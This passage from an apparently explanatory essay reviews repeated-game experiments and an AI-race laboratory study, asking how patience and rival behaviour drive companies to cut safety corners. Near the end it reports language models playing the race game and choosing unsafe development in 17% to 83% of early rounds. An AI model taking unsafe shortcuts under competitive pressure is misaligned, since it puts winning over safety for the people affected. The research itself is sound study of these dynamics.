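| Below δ* | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| At or above δ* | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Below the risk-dominance threshold | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| At or above the risk-dominance threshold | 54% | 56% | 63% |

As the theory predicts, cooperation mostly disappeared below δ* once people had some practice. But only about half of the participants cooperated above δ*, and fewer than two thirds did above the stricter threshold. When δ was between the two thresholds, people cooperated about as rarely as in games played only once. The cash-burning lab is in that range at its middle values.

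In one experiment, participants wrote down their strategies for a game with payoffs that put δ* at 0.72 and the risk-dominance threshold at 0.82. At δ = 0.5, 53% chose to defect in every round. At 0.75, between the two thresholds, 47% still did. Above both thresholds, the share was 14% at δ = 0.9 and 22% at 0.95.

Another experiment in the survey used payoffs that match the labs' game after rescaling. Its δ was 0.75, close to the middle estimates for the founder-controlled lab and the lab inside a parent company. Researchers estimated from the participants' choices that 30% always defected, 61% used the grim trigger or tit-for-tat, and 9% opened by defecting and then copied their partner's last move. These percentages are rough because only 22 people took part. If labs behaved like them, about four in ten would start by cutting corners, even though they were patient enough to pass both thresholds.

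Practice also made people respond more strongly to δ. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 would increase the cooperation rate from 49% to 62% in the first game, and from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth. The labs will play their game once, so the first-game estimates may be the better guide, and there a very large difference in patience changed behaviour only modestly.

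### An AI race in the laboratory

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han came closer to the labs' situation in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them up and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

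Unsafe choices created a risk of a setback, in which the winner could lose everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. They also expected players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict their choices, but it did not. In the group with a 10% maximum risk, which the researchers added later, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time.

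The payoffs may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. If both players always chose safe development, they would tie and share the prize. A player who chose unsafe development once in nine rounds, against a rival who never did, would win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that player's risk of a setback would be only 10%. A lab might similarly gain a lot by skipping one test to release a model ahead of a rival.

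The rival's last choice mattered more. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one in the previous round. This fits a rule like tit-for-tat, which would help sustain restraint if both players started out safely. But a single unsafe choice could set off a run of them.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. This result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they caution against interpreting the results as causal, because each choice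 also depends on what happened earlier in the race.

The experiment doesn't test the threshold directly. When both players chose unsafe development, each earned 2 points in the round, compared with 1 point each when both chose safe development. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, joint unsafe development was therefore not a punishment. The reasons to choose safe development were the risk of a setback and the hope that the rival would stay safe too.

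In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for the human players. Individual people also varied much more than repeated runs of any one model.

These percentages are a poor guide to how a company, or even a capable AI agent, would behave. Pham and colleagues tested how well a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Relabelling the two choices could also change its decisions, although the game stayed the same.

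### What laboratory games leave out

Participants in laboratory games don't have to raise money, satisfy shareholders or guess when advanced AI will arrive, so the experiments can suggest how people behave at a given δ but not what a company's δ is. Players also see each move as soon as the round ends, so the games have no response delay, the input that most often changed the conclusion in the estimates above.

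People in these studies play for a few dollars or pounds and decide alone. In a lab, a careless release may need the agreement of managers, safety staff and lawyers, any of whom might object, leak the plan or resign. Needing their agreement could make a company more careful than one person, or less careful if nobody feels responsible for the decision. In the AI race experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so we can't tell from it whether people hold back to protect others.

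Participants also know the payoffs, while labs have to guess them. Suppose two labs are equally patient, each with a δ of 0.74. If one thinks that cutting corners alone would earn 5, its threshold is 0.5 and it is willing to hold back. If the other thinks it would earn 9, its threshold is 0.75 and it cuts corners.
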